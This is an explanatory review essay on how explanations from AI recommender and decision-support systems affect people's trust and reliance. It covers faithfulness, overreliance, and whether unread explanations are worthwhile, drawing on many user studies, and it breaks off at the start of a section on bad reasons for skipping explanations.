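# Trust and manipulation through AI explanations that people skip or misread

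## What explanations are meant to do and how trust is measured

Software that gives advice often explains it. A shopping site shows which past purchases led to a suggestion, and a program that screens loan applications shows which facts counted against an applicant. An explanation, in this sense, is what a system tells a user about why it gave the advice or why the advice is right. Designers add explanations to help people understand and check the advice, and partly to win their trust.

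*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026) points to earlier findings that people can feel a system is transparent, and trust it, without consulting its explanations, as long as they know the explanations are available. For example, a hypothetical film app might show the line "Recommended because it suits your profile" under a film's title. A user might notice the line, tap the film without reading it, and afterwards trust the app a little more than she would have without it. The same words could have appeared under any film, so they gave her no grounds for the extra trust.

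The film app is a recommender system, software that picks items such as films, products or news for a person. A decision-support system advises a person who makes the final decision, as when a bank's software advises a loan officer. Nunes and Jannach (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support and Recommender Systems*, treat both as "advice-giving systems". They searched four databases, found 1,209 papers and kept 217 studies of the explanations such systems give end users. People have hoped that explanations would build trust since the early expert systems, rule-based programs that often supported medical decisions. Many of those programs explained a conclusion by printing the chain of rules that had led to it, which non-experts found hard to follow.

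Feature-importance explanations, a common modern form, show how much each input counted towards the output. Here is one for a single loan application, with invented numbers. The system recommends approval at 45 points or more.

| Input | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Starting score | 50 |
| Income | +18 |
| Six years in the same job | +6 |
| Existing debt | −9 |
| Two missed payments last year | −31 |
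| **Final score** | **34** |

The system advises refusal because of the missed payments. Without them, the score would have been 65. A loan officer who reads the table and knows that a bank error caused the two missed payments has a good reason to overrule the advice. She learns nothing about the applicant if she only notices that there is a table.

### Seven aims, and whose they are

Tintarev and Masthoff, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* (2012), list seven things that an explanation can be for.

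| Aim | What the explanation should do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Show how the system works |
| Scrutability | Give people a way to point out the system's mistakes |
| Trust | Make people more confident in the system |
| Effectiveness | Lead people to choices that suit them |
| Persuasiveness | Get people to take up or purchase the item |
| Efficiency | Shorten the time a decision takes |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more pleasant to use |

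One explanation rarely serves all seven aims. For example, an explanation can be effective without being transparent. "It is a funny comedy" may help someone choose a film well even if the system picked the film because people with similar ratings liked it.

Some of the aims conflict, most obviously persuasiveness and effectiveness. Tintarev and Masthoff separate the two with a measure from Bilgic and Mooney. A person rates a film after reading only the explanation, watches the film, and rates it again. The smaller the gap between the ratings, the more effective the explanation. If the rating falls from four stars to two, the explanation led the person to overrate the film. In four studies of films and cameras, tailoring explanations to each user's tastes made them less effective, contrary to what Tintarev and Masthoff expected, though it sometimes left users more satisfied.

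Trust can conflict with efficiency, because a fuller explanation takes longer to read. In an experiment by Felfernig and Gula with 116 participants, included in Nunes and Jannach's review, listing the pros and cons of an option raised trust and satisfaction compared with no explanation but made people less efficient. Transparency also does not always increase trust. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that an honest account may be hard to understand, or may reveal that the system does something its users dislike.

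These conflicts matter more because the aims serve different people. According to *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems* (2022), effectiveness mainly benefits users, while persuasiveness mainly benefits providers. A shop that wants to sell more may therefore do best with an explanation that highlights attractive features and leaves out how the system chose the product.

Nunes and Jannach sort objectives into three levels. The top level contains the goals of the provider or another stakeholder, such as getting users to accept a suggestion or to come back. The middle level contains the qualities that users perceive in the system, such as usefulness, ease of use and trust. The bottom level contains the purposes of the explanation itself, which are transparency, effectiveness, efficiency and persuasiveness. Tintarev and Masthoff count trust as an aim in its own right, but here it is a means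 to the stakeholder's goals. For example, a film company may tell a user that a recommendation is based on her profile so that she trusts the system and is more likely to return the next week.

The scheme also separates transparency from perceived transparency. A system is transparent if its explanation gives the user what she needs to understand how it reached its advice. It has perceived transparency if she believes it shows how it works, even if the information on the screen does not match what the system does. The line in the film app provides only perceived transparency. Weller's *Transparency* (2017) raises the worry that a company might soothe users with a placebic explanation, which has the form of a reason but gives no information.

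For most of the field's history, designers did not check which of these objectives their explanations met. Of the 190 studies in Nunes and Jannach's review that proposed a new technique or tool, only 40 evaluated it with anything more than a toy example.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the system did, while its plausibility is how convincing it sounds to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on keeping the two separate because researchers often measure plausibility and report it as if it were faithfulness.

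Suppose the loan software had in fact relied on the applicant's postcode, and a separate program, trained on explanations written by people, had produced the table above. The loan officer would find the table convincing because missed payments are the sort of reason she expects, but it would be false. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes for the system's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

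People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the system relied on, by examining it more closely. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the system well enough to judge this would not need the explanation. They also show that an explanation can improve users' decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. None of the highlights show what the system relied on, but users soon do better with them than without them because the sensible-looking ones accompany right answers.

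Testing faithfulness means testing the system itself. One method deletes the words that an explanation marks as most important and checks whether the output changes. If it does not, those words probably mattered less than the explanation indicated. Such tests also rest on assumptions. The loan table, for instance, treats each input's contribution as separate, but in a complex model the effect of debt may depend on income. Different tests can also disagree about the same explanation, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

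### What people report and what they do

Researchers measure trust either by asking people about it in a questionnaire (reported trust) or by observing their behaviour, such as whether they follow the advice (reliance). The two measures may not agree. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, trace the distinction to Lee and See, who defined trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour.

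Many researchers measure reported trust with a questionnaire that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. *PADTHAI-MM* (2024) describes it as having 12 items, each with a seven-point scale. Researchers measure reliance by counting decisions. The agreement fraction is the share of decisions in which a person ends up agreeing with the system, and the switch fraction is the share in which a person changes an earlier answer after seeing the advice.

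Measures of trust and reliance often give different results. In interviews and think-aloud sessions for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied more on the AI, which they could reach easily and question anonymously. Higher trust scores also need not mean better performance. *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (2023) compared two versions of a tool, one designed to score well on a checklist of trustworthy features and the other to score badly. People trusted the higher-scoring version more on the Jian questionnaire (an average of 4.62 against 4.18) and spent longer on the task with it, but their performance was not significantly different.

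In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, participants who reported more trust in the AI were more likely to follow its advice. They used its explanations only slightly more than others did (a correlation of 0.26, where 1 is a perfect match) and used the underlying evidence less (−0.29). One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". These correlations are modest and don't show whether trust makes people check less or checking less makes people trust more. Still, a high trust score is poor evidence that someone has checked the advice.

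Few studies record whether participants looked at the explanation. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 papers reporting 121 user studies. Of the 126 measurements it counted, 13 logged what people did with an explanation, such as opening it or spending time on it. The others relied mainly on what people said about it. Zhang and colleagues also warn against confusing trust in an explanation with trust in the system. A borrower might believe a bank's statement that it scores people by postcode, and trust the bank less because of it.

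### Overreliance and warranted trust

Following advice is good or bad depending on the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that take this into account. The simplest scheme it describes has four outcomes.

| | The person follows the advice | The person does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
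| **The advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

Overreliance means following wrong advice. An invented example shows why agreement alone is a bad measure. Software recommends approving or refusing each of 100 loans, and 80 of its recommendations are right. Marta follows all of them, so she gets 80 decisions right. Jonas follows 70 of the 80 right recommendations and 5 of the 20 wrong ones. He agrees with the software only 75 per cent of the time but gets 85 decisions right, because he rejects 15 of its wrong recommendations. If a new explanation led Jonas to behave like Marta, his agreement would rise by 25 percentage points, but his right decisions would fall from 85 to 80.

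The four-way table doesn't show whether the advice changed the person's decision. A person who would have approved the loan anyway has not relied on the advice to approve it. In most of the experiments in the review, people therefore decide once before they see the advice and again afterwards. Researchers can then count how often people switched when they started out wrong and the system was right, and how often they kept their decision when they started out right and the system was wrong. Raees and Papangelis conclude that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

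Trust is warranted when it is caused by the system's actual trustworthiness. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) illustrates this with a polished interface. Polished interfaces and accurate models often go together because a generous budget may pay for both. But if the interface causes a user's trust, that trust is unwarranted, even while the model is accurate and the user comes to no harm, because it would persist if the model's accuracy collapsed. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also notes that trust can be at an appropriate level without being warranted.

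This suggests an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust, change how good the system is, and measure their trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. In the film app, researchers could replace the recommendations with random titles and keep the line about the user's profile. If her trust stayed the same, it did not depend on the quality of the recommendations. The test is fair only if users can notice the change, which they cannot do if they never learn whether the advice was right. Jacovi and Miller add that trust requires risk, so asking people whether they trust a system on a task where they have nothing to lose does not measure trust.

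### Three views of unread explanations

Some people think explanations are worth offering even if few users read them. Others reply that reading an explanation often takes more time and effort than it is worth, so skipping it can be sensible. A more suspicious view is that trust gained from an explanation nobody has examined is unearned and open to abuse. This abuse includes manipulation, which misdirects a person's judgement instead of informing it.

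## The case for offering explanations that few people read

Advocates of AI explanations can accept that most users will skip them. They compare an explanation to a company's published audit. Few shareholders read the auditor's report, but many feel safer because it exists. They have some reason to, since an outside accountant has examined the figures and any analyst who doubts them can read the report. On this view, the number of users who open an explanation is a poor measure of its value, because much of the benefit goes to people who never open it.

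### Reassurance

The reassurance argument is that people have more reason to trust a system if they know an explanation is available. A company with something to hide would rather not publish its reasons, so a company's willingness to publish them is evidence in its favour.

Suppose half of all lenders treat applicants fairly, and 90 per cent of the fair ones explain their refusals, but only 30 per cent of the unfair ones risk doing so. These numbers are invented. Out of 100 lenders, 45 fair ones and 15 unfair ones offer explanations. An applicant who notices that a lender offers explanations can therefore raise her estimate that the lender is fair from 50 per cent to 75 per cent (45 out of 60), even if she reads none of them.

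The most direct evidence that people react this way is thin. Hirschmeier and Schoder's *An Approach to Explanations for Public Radio Recommendations* (2020) found that people can trust a system without consulting its explanations, but this account of the finding relies on one sentence by Halimeh and colleagues, which gives no sample size or measure of trust. A proper test would compare people who never open an available explanation with people who are not offered one.

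Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton (2008), in *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents*, studied test users of CALO, a software assistant that learned from its user and acted on her behalf. They identified eight themes that affected trust. They judged that having explanations available could address most of the users' concerns, but did not measure whether it increased trust.

In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) asked 213 people to adjust a virtual egg cooker until it produced a soft-boiled egg. The recommended settings came from Bayesian optimisation, a method that tries some settings and uses the results to choose which to try next. Each person cooked three eggs with only the recommendation, then three more with an explanation of which settings to leave alone and what range to try for the others, with five attempts at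 each egg. One group saw the explanation as a bar chart, another as rules and a third as ordinary sentences. Reported trust rose in all three groups.

| Format of the explanation | Trust score without it | Trust score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 56.4 | 59.9 |
| Bar chart | 60.2 | 62.8 |
| Sentences | 59.3 | 60.9 |
| All participants | 58.6 | 61.2 |

The overall gain of 2.6 points is small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. All three formats carried the same truthful and useful information, and the share of perfect eggs rose from 29 to 54 per cent. People may therefore have trusted the system more because it had helped them, not simply because it gave an explanation. The eggs without explanations always came first, so practice may account for part of both gains. The experiment supports offering good explanations to people who use them, but it does not show what effect unread explanations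 have.

An unread explanation may also have little effect. *Discussion and conclusion*, the closing chapter of a University of Amsterdam dissertation on explainable recommender systems, treats visual attention as the mechanism through which explanations work. However, a user who notices the link to an explanation without opening it has still paid it some attention.

### The rare case

The rare-case argument is that people can often ignore an explanation with little harm until the rare occasion when they badly need it. Suppose a lender decides 10,000 applications a year and wrongly refuses 50 of them because of a false record, such as a missed payment that never happened. The other 9,950 applicants lose little by ignoring the table that explains their result, but each of the 50 can use it to find the false entry in a minute and dispute it. If the lender removed the table because only one applicant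 in 200 opened it, it might be taking it away from the people who needed it.

People can benefit from having explanations available without reading every one. A person can wait to read one until a result surprises her or a mistake would be serious. This partly answers the complaint that reading explanations takes more effort than it is worth.

People who read explanations only when something goes wrong must first notice that it has. A refusal is hard to miss, but an applicant who gets a loan at a slightly higher interest rate than she deserved may never suspect an error, and a doctor who receives a wrong but believable reading has no obvious reason to check it. The case for offering explanations that few people read is therefore much stronger for errors that people notice than for errors that look like ordinary advice.

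### Readers who protect everyone else

Experts, journalists and regulators may read explanations that ordinary users skip. According to the third-party-reader argument, a few such readers can protect everyone else. For example, suppose an app shows 50,000 users the same false claim about how it picks products, and only one user in 1,000 examines it. If each of those 50 readers has an independent 5 per cent chance of spotting the falsehood, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. If that reader complains publicly, the claim may be corrected for all 50,000 users.

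The arithmetic works only if everyone sees the same claim. Many explanations are personal, unlike an audit, which is a single public document. In Halimeh and colleagues' experiments, a language model wrote a separate explanation for each pairing of a person and a product while the person was using the system. If one of those explanations is false, only one user can notice, and no journalist will come across it. Halimeh and colleagues addressed this by auditing the generated text, partly with human reviewers, to check its sustainability claims against verified facts about the products. Outside readers of personal explanations would need something similar, such as a stored sample they can inspect.

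Sometimes the third party is a professional who works for the person affected. Patients at a sleep clinic depend on trained scorers, who go through overnight recordings and mark arousals (brief disruptions of sleep). In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) had eight professional scorers do this unaided, with an AI's suggestions alone, and with suggestions plus explanations. The explanations included the AI's confidence and the signals that had most influenced each suggestion. The AI helped either from the start or only in a review afterwards. In the review, the scorers' median performance at identifying arousals was about 30 per cent better with explanations than with unexplained suggestions. Explanations and reviews both took extra time, and most scorers preferred to have help from the start.

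This evidence about expert readers is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. Each condition used a different patient's recording, and the AI alone was somewhat more accurate on the recording used for the review with explanations (0.85 against 0.79 on a scale that penalises missed arousals heavily). Kraft and colleagues also judged the scorers against the clinical standard they had used to train the AI, so a scorer could appear to improve simply by agreeing with the AI more often.

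Seven of the eight scorers were willing to adopt the system with minor changes or none, and some of that willingness may have been misplaced trust. The explanation method compared each recording with random noise, which Kraft and colleagues acknowledge could distort the results for some signals. They saw any unfaithful explanations as a chance to find out whether scorers would notice. The scorers had at least one reason for suspicion, because a summary chart ranked breathing movements and pulse as the most influential signals, although clinical guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the brain-activity recording. The AI may have used breathing and pulse as indirect clues, or the chart may have misrepresented what it used. Scorers could not tell which from the chart alone, and their willingness to adopt the system is not evidence that they had looked into it.

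### Discipline on the provider

An explanation might also do some good before anyone reads it. The discipline argument is that a provider that has to give reasons will avoid decisions it would be embarrassed to explain. A bank that must state a reason for each refusal cannot easily reject people because of the street they live on, since it would have to admit this or lie. Its staff may also discover, while drafting the reasons, that they cannot defend one of their own rules. The bank only has to expect that somebody might read its reasons. This argument is based on incentives, and no experiment described here tests it.

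The case for offering explanations that few people read seems plausible in public broadcasting. *Towards Explanations of Anti-Recommender Content in Public Radio* (Hirschmeier, 2019) considers broadcasters that receive public money and must serve the public interest in return. Their personal radio streams have to include some items that a listener's tastes would not have selected, and these may need explaining. German public broadcasters answer to broadcasting councils. A broadcaster that could not justify its selections to its council would have a reason to change them, even if no listener opened an explanation.

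A provider can also respond to the duty by improving its explanations without changing its conduct. If the bank's software relies on postcodes but the bank can safely give "missed payments" as the reason, having to explain itself is almost no burden.

### Why some trust may be unavoidable

Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) argue in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* that people will sometimes have to trust AI without understanding it, because a successful explanation can be out of reach even when everyone involved is honest and motivated.

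They model explanation as a search. The explainer knows a certain number of concepts, *N*, and the listener already knows *K* of them, but neither party knows which ones they share. The explainer tries one concept after another until she finds a shared one, from which she can build a path to the new idea. In the easiest case, where every concept connects directly to every other, the expected number of attempts is

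*N* / (*K* + 1)

With 300 concepts, 10 of them shared, this comes to about 27 attempts, and with only two shared it comes to 100. The formula also implies that an explainer who knows more will need longer to explain herself to the same listener, if the number of shared concepts stays the same.

Each attempt at an explanation takes time, and each failure makes the parties less hopeful that the next attempt will succeed. Suppose they start with no idea how many concepts they share, so that every amount of overlap seems equally likely. The first attempt has a one-in-two chance of success, but if it fails, the second has a chance of only about one in three. If the time spent on an attempt is worth 40 per cent as much as a successful explanation, they should stop after one failure. They may be right to stop even if they share many concepts.

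This partly supports the case for unread explanations. If full understanding is often impractical, it is unreasonable to demand that people understand a system before they trust it. But in the model, an explanation either succeeds or fails, while in practice a partial one can be enough. It can show an applicant that the scoring software wrongly recorded a missed payment, even if she doesn't understand how the software works.

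The model also does not imply that people should trust a system merely because it displays an explanation. Truong and colleagues instead recommend basing trust on independent verification and track records, which they compare to how people trust calculators that have consistently given right answers. They warn that language models can produce convincing but spurious explanations, and that people who accept these may ask for fewer real ones later.

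An experiment on track records supports their recommendation. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024) had 609 people run a simulated bread shop, ordering loaves before they knew the day's demand. Most also received recommendations from an AI, which earned more than 91.5 per cent of participants did. People who learned nothing specific about how the AI worked followed it in 45.2 per cent of rounds. Those who got the fullest explanation, and answered questions to confirm they understood it, followed it in only 35.7 per cent. Altintas and colleagues suspect that seeing the method made people believe they could work out a better order themselves. Showing participants the AI's accumulated profit beside their own, by contrast, increased their trust in its recommendations.

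### When trust in an unread explanation is warranted

Trust is warranted only if it depends on whether the system is actually trustworthy. Someone who has not read an explanation cannot ensure this herself, so other people have to do it for her. Somebody must check the explanations, and providers must face consequences for false ones.

In the lender example, the applicant's estimate rose to 75 per cent only because unfair lenders offered explanations less often than fair ones. If unfair lenders can invent respectable reasons without risk, 90 per cent of them will offer explanations too, and her estimate should stay at 50 per cent. The deterrent is the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty. Suppose false explanations earn a lender €100,000 a year and the penalty, in fines or lost customers, is €1 million. With a 2 per cent yearly chance of detection, the expected cost is €20,000,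 so lying is profitable. With a 20 per cent chance, the expected cost is €200,000, which is more than the lender gains.

The reassurance argument holds only if checks and penalties keep false explanations rare, because users who never open an explanation would feel equally reassured by a true one and a false one. The discipline argument also depends on checks and penalties, since a provider that expects no check can tidy up its stated reasons without changing what it does.

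Third-party readers can check explanations, but reading alone cannot show whether an explanation is faithful. A regulator would need to test the system itself, for instance by changing an applicant's postcode to see whether the decision changes. It would also need the power to impose a penalty, or enough publicity to drive customers away. With that access and power, the third-party-reader argument holds, and it can also support the reassurance and discipline arguments.

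The rare-case argument depends least on outside checks, because the wrongly refused applicant can compare the table with her own bank statements even if no regulator has ever looked at it. She could still be misled by a false reason that fits her records, such as a real missed payment that played no part in the decision. But the chance of catching a false record is a good reason to offer the table to every applicant. The 9,950 who don't open it learn nothing from it about whether the lender deserves their trust.

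## The case that reading an explanation is often not worth the effort

On this view, people who skip explanations are often right to, because reading them would take time and would not change what they do. For *Are Explanations Always Important?*, Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012) interviewed 21 people about software that adapts to its users. The interviewees tended to think viewing an explanation would not be worth the effort. Another 14 people then kept a diary of their daily use of such software for two weeks, and wanted an explanation in only 7 per cent of their entries.

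Bunt and colleagues chose systems already in everyday use, which they called "low-cost". *Exploring the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Putnam and Conati, 2019) describes them as systems that help with low-cost decisions, and gives Google's suggestions as an example. If a search engine suggests the wrong phrase, the user ignores it and keeps typing, so an explanation could save a second or two at most. The same people might have wanted explanations far more often from software that advised them on a mortgage.

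Bunt's participants may also have had little use for what they learned. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, point out that the participants had no direct control over how the systems reasoned. Learning why a system made a mistake is less useful to someone who cannot correct it.

### A rule for when to read

A simple rule fits these findings. Reading an explanation is worthwhile if

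*p* × *g* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that reading improves the choice, *g* is the gain if it does, and *c* is the cost of reading. The rule is a simplified form of what Kulesza and colleagues call the Attention Investment Model, which predicts that people will use even a costly explanation if they expect the benefits to outweigh the time it takes and the risk of getting nothing back.

Here is the rule applied to two pieces of advice, with invented numbers and everything measured in time.

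| | Film suggestion | Advice to have an operation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that reading improves the choice (*p*) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Gain if it does (*g*) | 20 minutes of a dull film avoided | 14 days of recovery from a needless operation avoided |
| Expected gain (*p* × *g*) | 12 seconds | About 202 minutes |
| Cost of reading (*c*) | 20 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Worth reading? | No | Yes |

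The medical explanation takes 15 times as long to read, but its expected benefit is about 40 times the value of the time spent reading it. It would still be worth reading even if it had only a one in 4,000 chance of helping.

For reading to improve a choice, the advice has to be wrong, the explanation has to reveal this, and the person has to act on it. Suppose the advice is wrong 10 per cent of the time, explanations reveal a fifth of the errors, and people act on half of those they notice. Then *p*, the chance that reading improves the choice, is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 1 per cent. If the system makes half as many errors, reading is worth half as much. A placebic explanation reveals no errors, so reading it is a waste of time even when the stakes are high. A patient who gets one should check the advice in some other way.

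The calculation changes if a person will use the same system many times. Suppose each of the film app's explanations has a 1-in-100 chance of revealing a lasting bias, such as a preference for the company's own productions. If knowing this would save the user two minutes on each of her next 200 choices, spending 20 seconds reading an explanation would save her an average of four minutes. She might sensibly read a few explanations when she starts using the app and then stop.

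The effort of reading an explanation also depends on what else a person is doing. In *Less or More* (2025), which tested explanations on very small devices, participants generally wanted to read as little as possible, and some wanted explanations only when they had attention to spare. A driver could reasonably skip an explanation that a person on a sofa would read.

But some people skip explanations without considering whether they are worth reading. *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024) reports why nine users of a tutoring program never opened the explanations of its hints. Four saw no need for them, two wanted to concentrate on the problem they were solving, and three had not noticed the button. The first six can fairly be described as deciding that the explanations weren't worth the effort, but the three who missed the button might have wanted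 to read them. In *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), six users skipped the explanations either because the hints were already clear or because they had not wanted explanations.

### Do people respond to costs and benefits?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people behave as such a rule predicts. Across five studies, 731 participants worked with a simulated AI to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. In most of the studies the AI was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people managed unaided in pilot studies.

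In a maze-solving experiment, some participants saw only the AI's suggested exit, while others also saw the route it had supposedly taken. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could find the mistake. A participant could follow the suggestion, solve the maze alone, or check the route. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that the route would reduce overreliance only if checking it was much easier than solving the maze.

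| Change | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|
| Highlighting the route on a small or medium maze | No clear difference |
| Highlighting the route on a large maze | Lower |
| Writing the route out as directions instead of highlighting it | Higher than with highlighting, and no different from showing no route |
| Turning the highlighting blue after the route crossed a wall | Lower than with any other version, at 0 per cent in a group of 15 people |
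| Raising the bonus for a right answer from 1 cent to 50 cents | Lower |

In the fifth study, participants could solve mazes with only the AI's suggestion or accept a lower payment to get an explanation too. Out of 100 credits, they gave up about 17 more for a highlighted route on a medium maze than on an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. They were willing to give up more pay for explanations that saved them more effort.

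Vasconcelos and colleagues give the example of guessing the calories in a meal from a photograph. If the AI explains its estimate by listing the calories in each ingredient, checking the list takes about as much effort as making the guess, so people have little reason to check. This may be why explanations failed to reduce overreliance in some earlier experiments.

The mazes make checking easy, because a route through a wall is unmistakably wrong. A loan officer can read every line of a feature-importance table without finding anything so conclusive. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose to use perfect explanations, and acknowledge that real systems do not provide them. They also used participants' answers to infer how much participants had checked. Their results are good evidence that people check more when checking is easy and the stakes are high, but don't show that people correctly judge whether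 checking is worth the effort, particularly when an explanation might be false.

### Short explanations can be poor value

Kulesza and colleagues found reasons to doubt that designers should make explanations as short as possible. They played 17 people up to eight songs chosen by a music recommender and gave them explanations on paper. The explanations differed in completeness (how much of the system they covered) and soundness (how truthfully each part described the system, which is close to faithfulness).

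Kulesza and colleagues expected a moderate amount of information to offer the most benefit for the effort and frustration involved. Instead, participants rated that balance best when the explanations were most complete. Those with complete but simplified explanations were more than three times as positive as those with less complete but sounder ones. But they also trusted the explanations least, and one of them could not understand why the system kept giving loudness as its reason. Most of the participants who understood the recommender best had explanations that were both complete and sound.

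Each group had only four or five people, so the differences may be due to chance. The participants also could hardly skip anything, since a researcher sat with them and asked about every song. They judged whether the reading was worth it only after doing it. A busy user has to guess beforehand, and a full page may put her off even if she would have been glad she read it.

Still, the result fits the rule. The line "Recommended because it suits your profile" takes only a second or two to read, but it is not worth reading because it cannot change anyone's choice. A longer explanation can be a better use of time if it tells people something they can act on.

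### Five seconds with an explanation

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) designed the study in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* to compare ways of presenting explanations, and assumed that participants would read all of them. The 283 people in their analysis each looked at data on 15 university students in Portugal and predicted whether each student would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice alone, saw an AI's prediction, and then made a final choice. One group saw only the prediction. The other three also saw a feature-importance explanation, either as coloured highlighting in the data table, as a bar chart or as text.

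In the second round of the study, which used the bar charts and the text, Spillner and colleagues tested participants' attention by hiding in one explanation an instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87 per cent failed this one. Participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8 per cent of cases.

Spillner and colleagues first suspected that almost nobody had taken the tasks seriously, but people who decided quickly were no less accurate.

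| Time taken over the final choice | Final choices that were right |
|---|---|
| Under 2 seconds | 75.1% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 73.3% |
| 5 to 20 seconds | 72.7% |
| Over 20 seconds | 66.8% |

People probably took longer over harder cases, so the table does not show that reading made them do worse. It does suggest that many could do the task well at a glance. Spillner and colleagues concluded that they had hidden the test too well, and that failing it did not mean a person was careless.

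The test also came when people had almost nothing to gain from reading. It was in the easiest of the 15 cases, everyone who saw it had already made the right choice, and the AI agreed with them. The 87 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how often people skip explanations in general. These participants might have read more carefully if the AI had contradicted them. Across all the cases, people took only about half as long (54 per cent) over their final choice when the AI agreed with their first one.

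It is often reasonable to skip an explanation when the AI agrees, but someone who reads explanations only after a disagreement will not catch any of the errors they share with the AI. Suppose a person is right 65 per cent of the time, an AI is right 73 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In a choice between two options, about one in six of the answers they agree on will be wrong. The share will be higher if they tend to make the same mistakes.

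When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 42.9 per cent of the time. They switched in 48 per cent of the cases where the AI was right and 34 per cent of those where it was wrong. This shows some ability to tell good advice from bad, but they still rejected about half of the advice that could have corrected them. Their accuracy rose from 65.5 per cent to 72.3 per cent. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases, or 73 per cent, so they would have done about as well by following it every time.

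Spending more time with an explanation did not reliably make people better judges of the advice. Compared with people who saw no explanation, those shown highlighting took 1.9 times as long to make their final choice, those shown bar charts 3.2 times and those shown text 4 times. Bar charts and text also made people more likely to switch. Text multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5, which would raise a 36 per cent chance to about 79 per cent, although the margin of error is very wide. The effect was much weaker among people with experience of AI.

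Among people without that experience, those who saw text switched in 77 per cent of cases when the AI was right and 73 per cent when it was wrong. The text persuaded them but hardly helped them tell right advice from wrong. For experienced people who saw text, the figures were 51 and 37 per cent. These comparisons come from small subgroups, and Spillner and colleagues present them as descriptive. They also ran the whole analysis after finding that their original assumption was false, so it is better suited to suggesting hypotheses than to confirming them.

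These results suggest that reading an explanation can make a choice worse, which the simple rule does not account for. This may have happened in the bread-shop experiment, where people who received the fullest explanation followed a successful AI less often. A more complete rule would subtract the chance that reading misleads a person, multiplied by the harm if it does. The case for skipping is then stronger when people cannot judge an explanation's quality.

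Spillner and colleagues studied paid volunteers on an online platform who had little at stake, and people may read more carefully in their own jobs. But the researchers say that they too often notice that a chatbot has given a source, yet take in little of what it contains.

### Wanting explanations and using them

People often say they want explanations. *Do News Consumers Want Explanations for Personalized News Rankings?* (ter Hoeve, Heruer and colleagues, 2017) asked users of Blendle, a Dutch news service, whether it would be useful to know more about why Blendle had chosen articles for them. Of the 120 who answered, 65 chose "yes" and 24 "somewhat".

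ter Hoeve and colleagues then ran a trial on the live service for 24 days. They randomly gave some users access to reasons, such as "Because you often read about" a topic, which appeared when a user moved the pointer over a small "i" icon. Only 9.8 per cent of these users looked at even one reason. Of the users who opened an article, about 1 per cent had seen the reason for it in the two minutes beforehand. People with access to reasons opened 0.33 per cent more articles than people without, a difference well within what chance would produce.

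The survey and the trial are not fully comparable. Ter Hoeve and colleagues sent the survey to 541 people, and those who answered may have been unusually interested in explanations. The survey also showed the reasons openly, while the trial hid them behind an icon that many users may not have noticed. Ter Hoeve and colleagues acknowledge that a more prominent design might have had different results.

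Even so, the rule would predict this gap. Saying yes in a questionnaire takes no effort, so any expected benefit is reason enough to do it. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) describes this as a general problem with asking people whether they want a particular explanation, since they tend to accept an offer that seems to require nothing from them. Using the explanation does take effort, and on Blendle the likely gain was small. Readers could usually judge an article from its headline and summary, and could ask for a refund if it disappointed them.

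The trial also provides weak evidence against the reassurance argument. If knowing that reasons were available had made users much more willing to accept Blendle's recommendations, the group with access to reasons should have opened more articles, but it did not. The evidence is weak because ter Hoeve and colleagues did not measure trust during the trial, and many users may not have known that the reasons were there.

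### Bad reasons for skipping

In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) found evidence that people misjudge what explanations are worth and avoid explanations whose contents they would rather not know. Both tendencies would weaken the case for skipping explanations.

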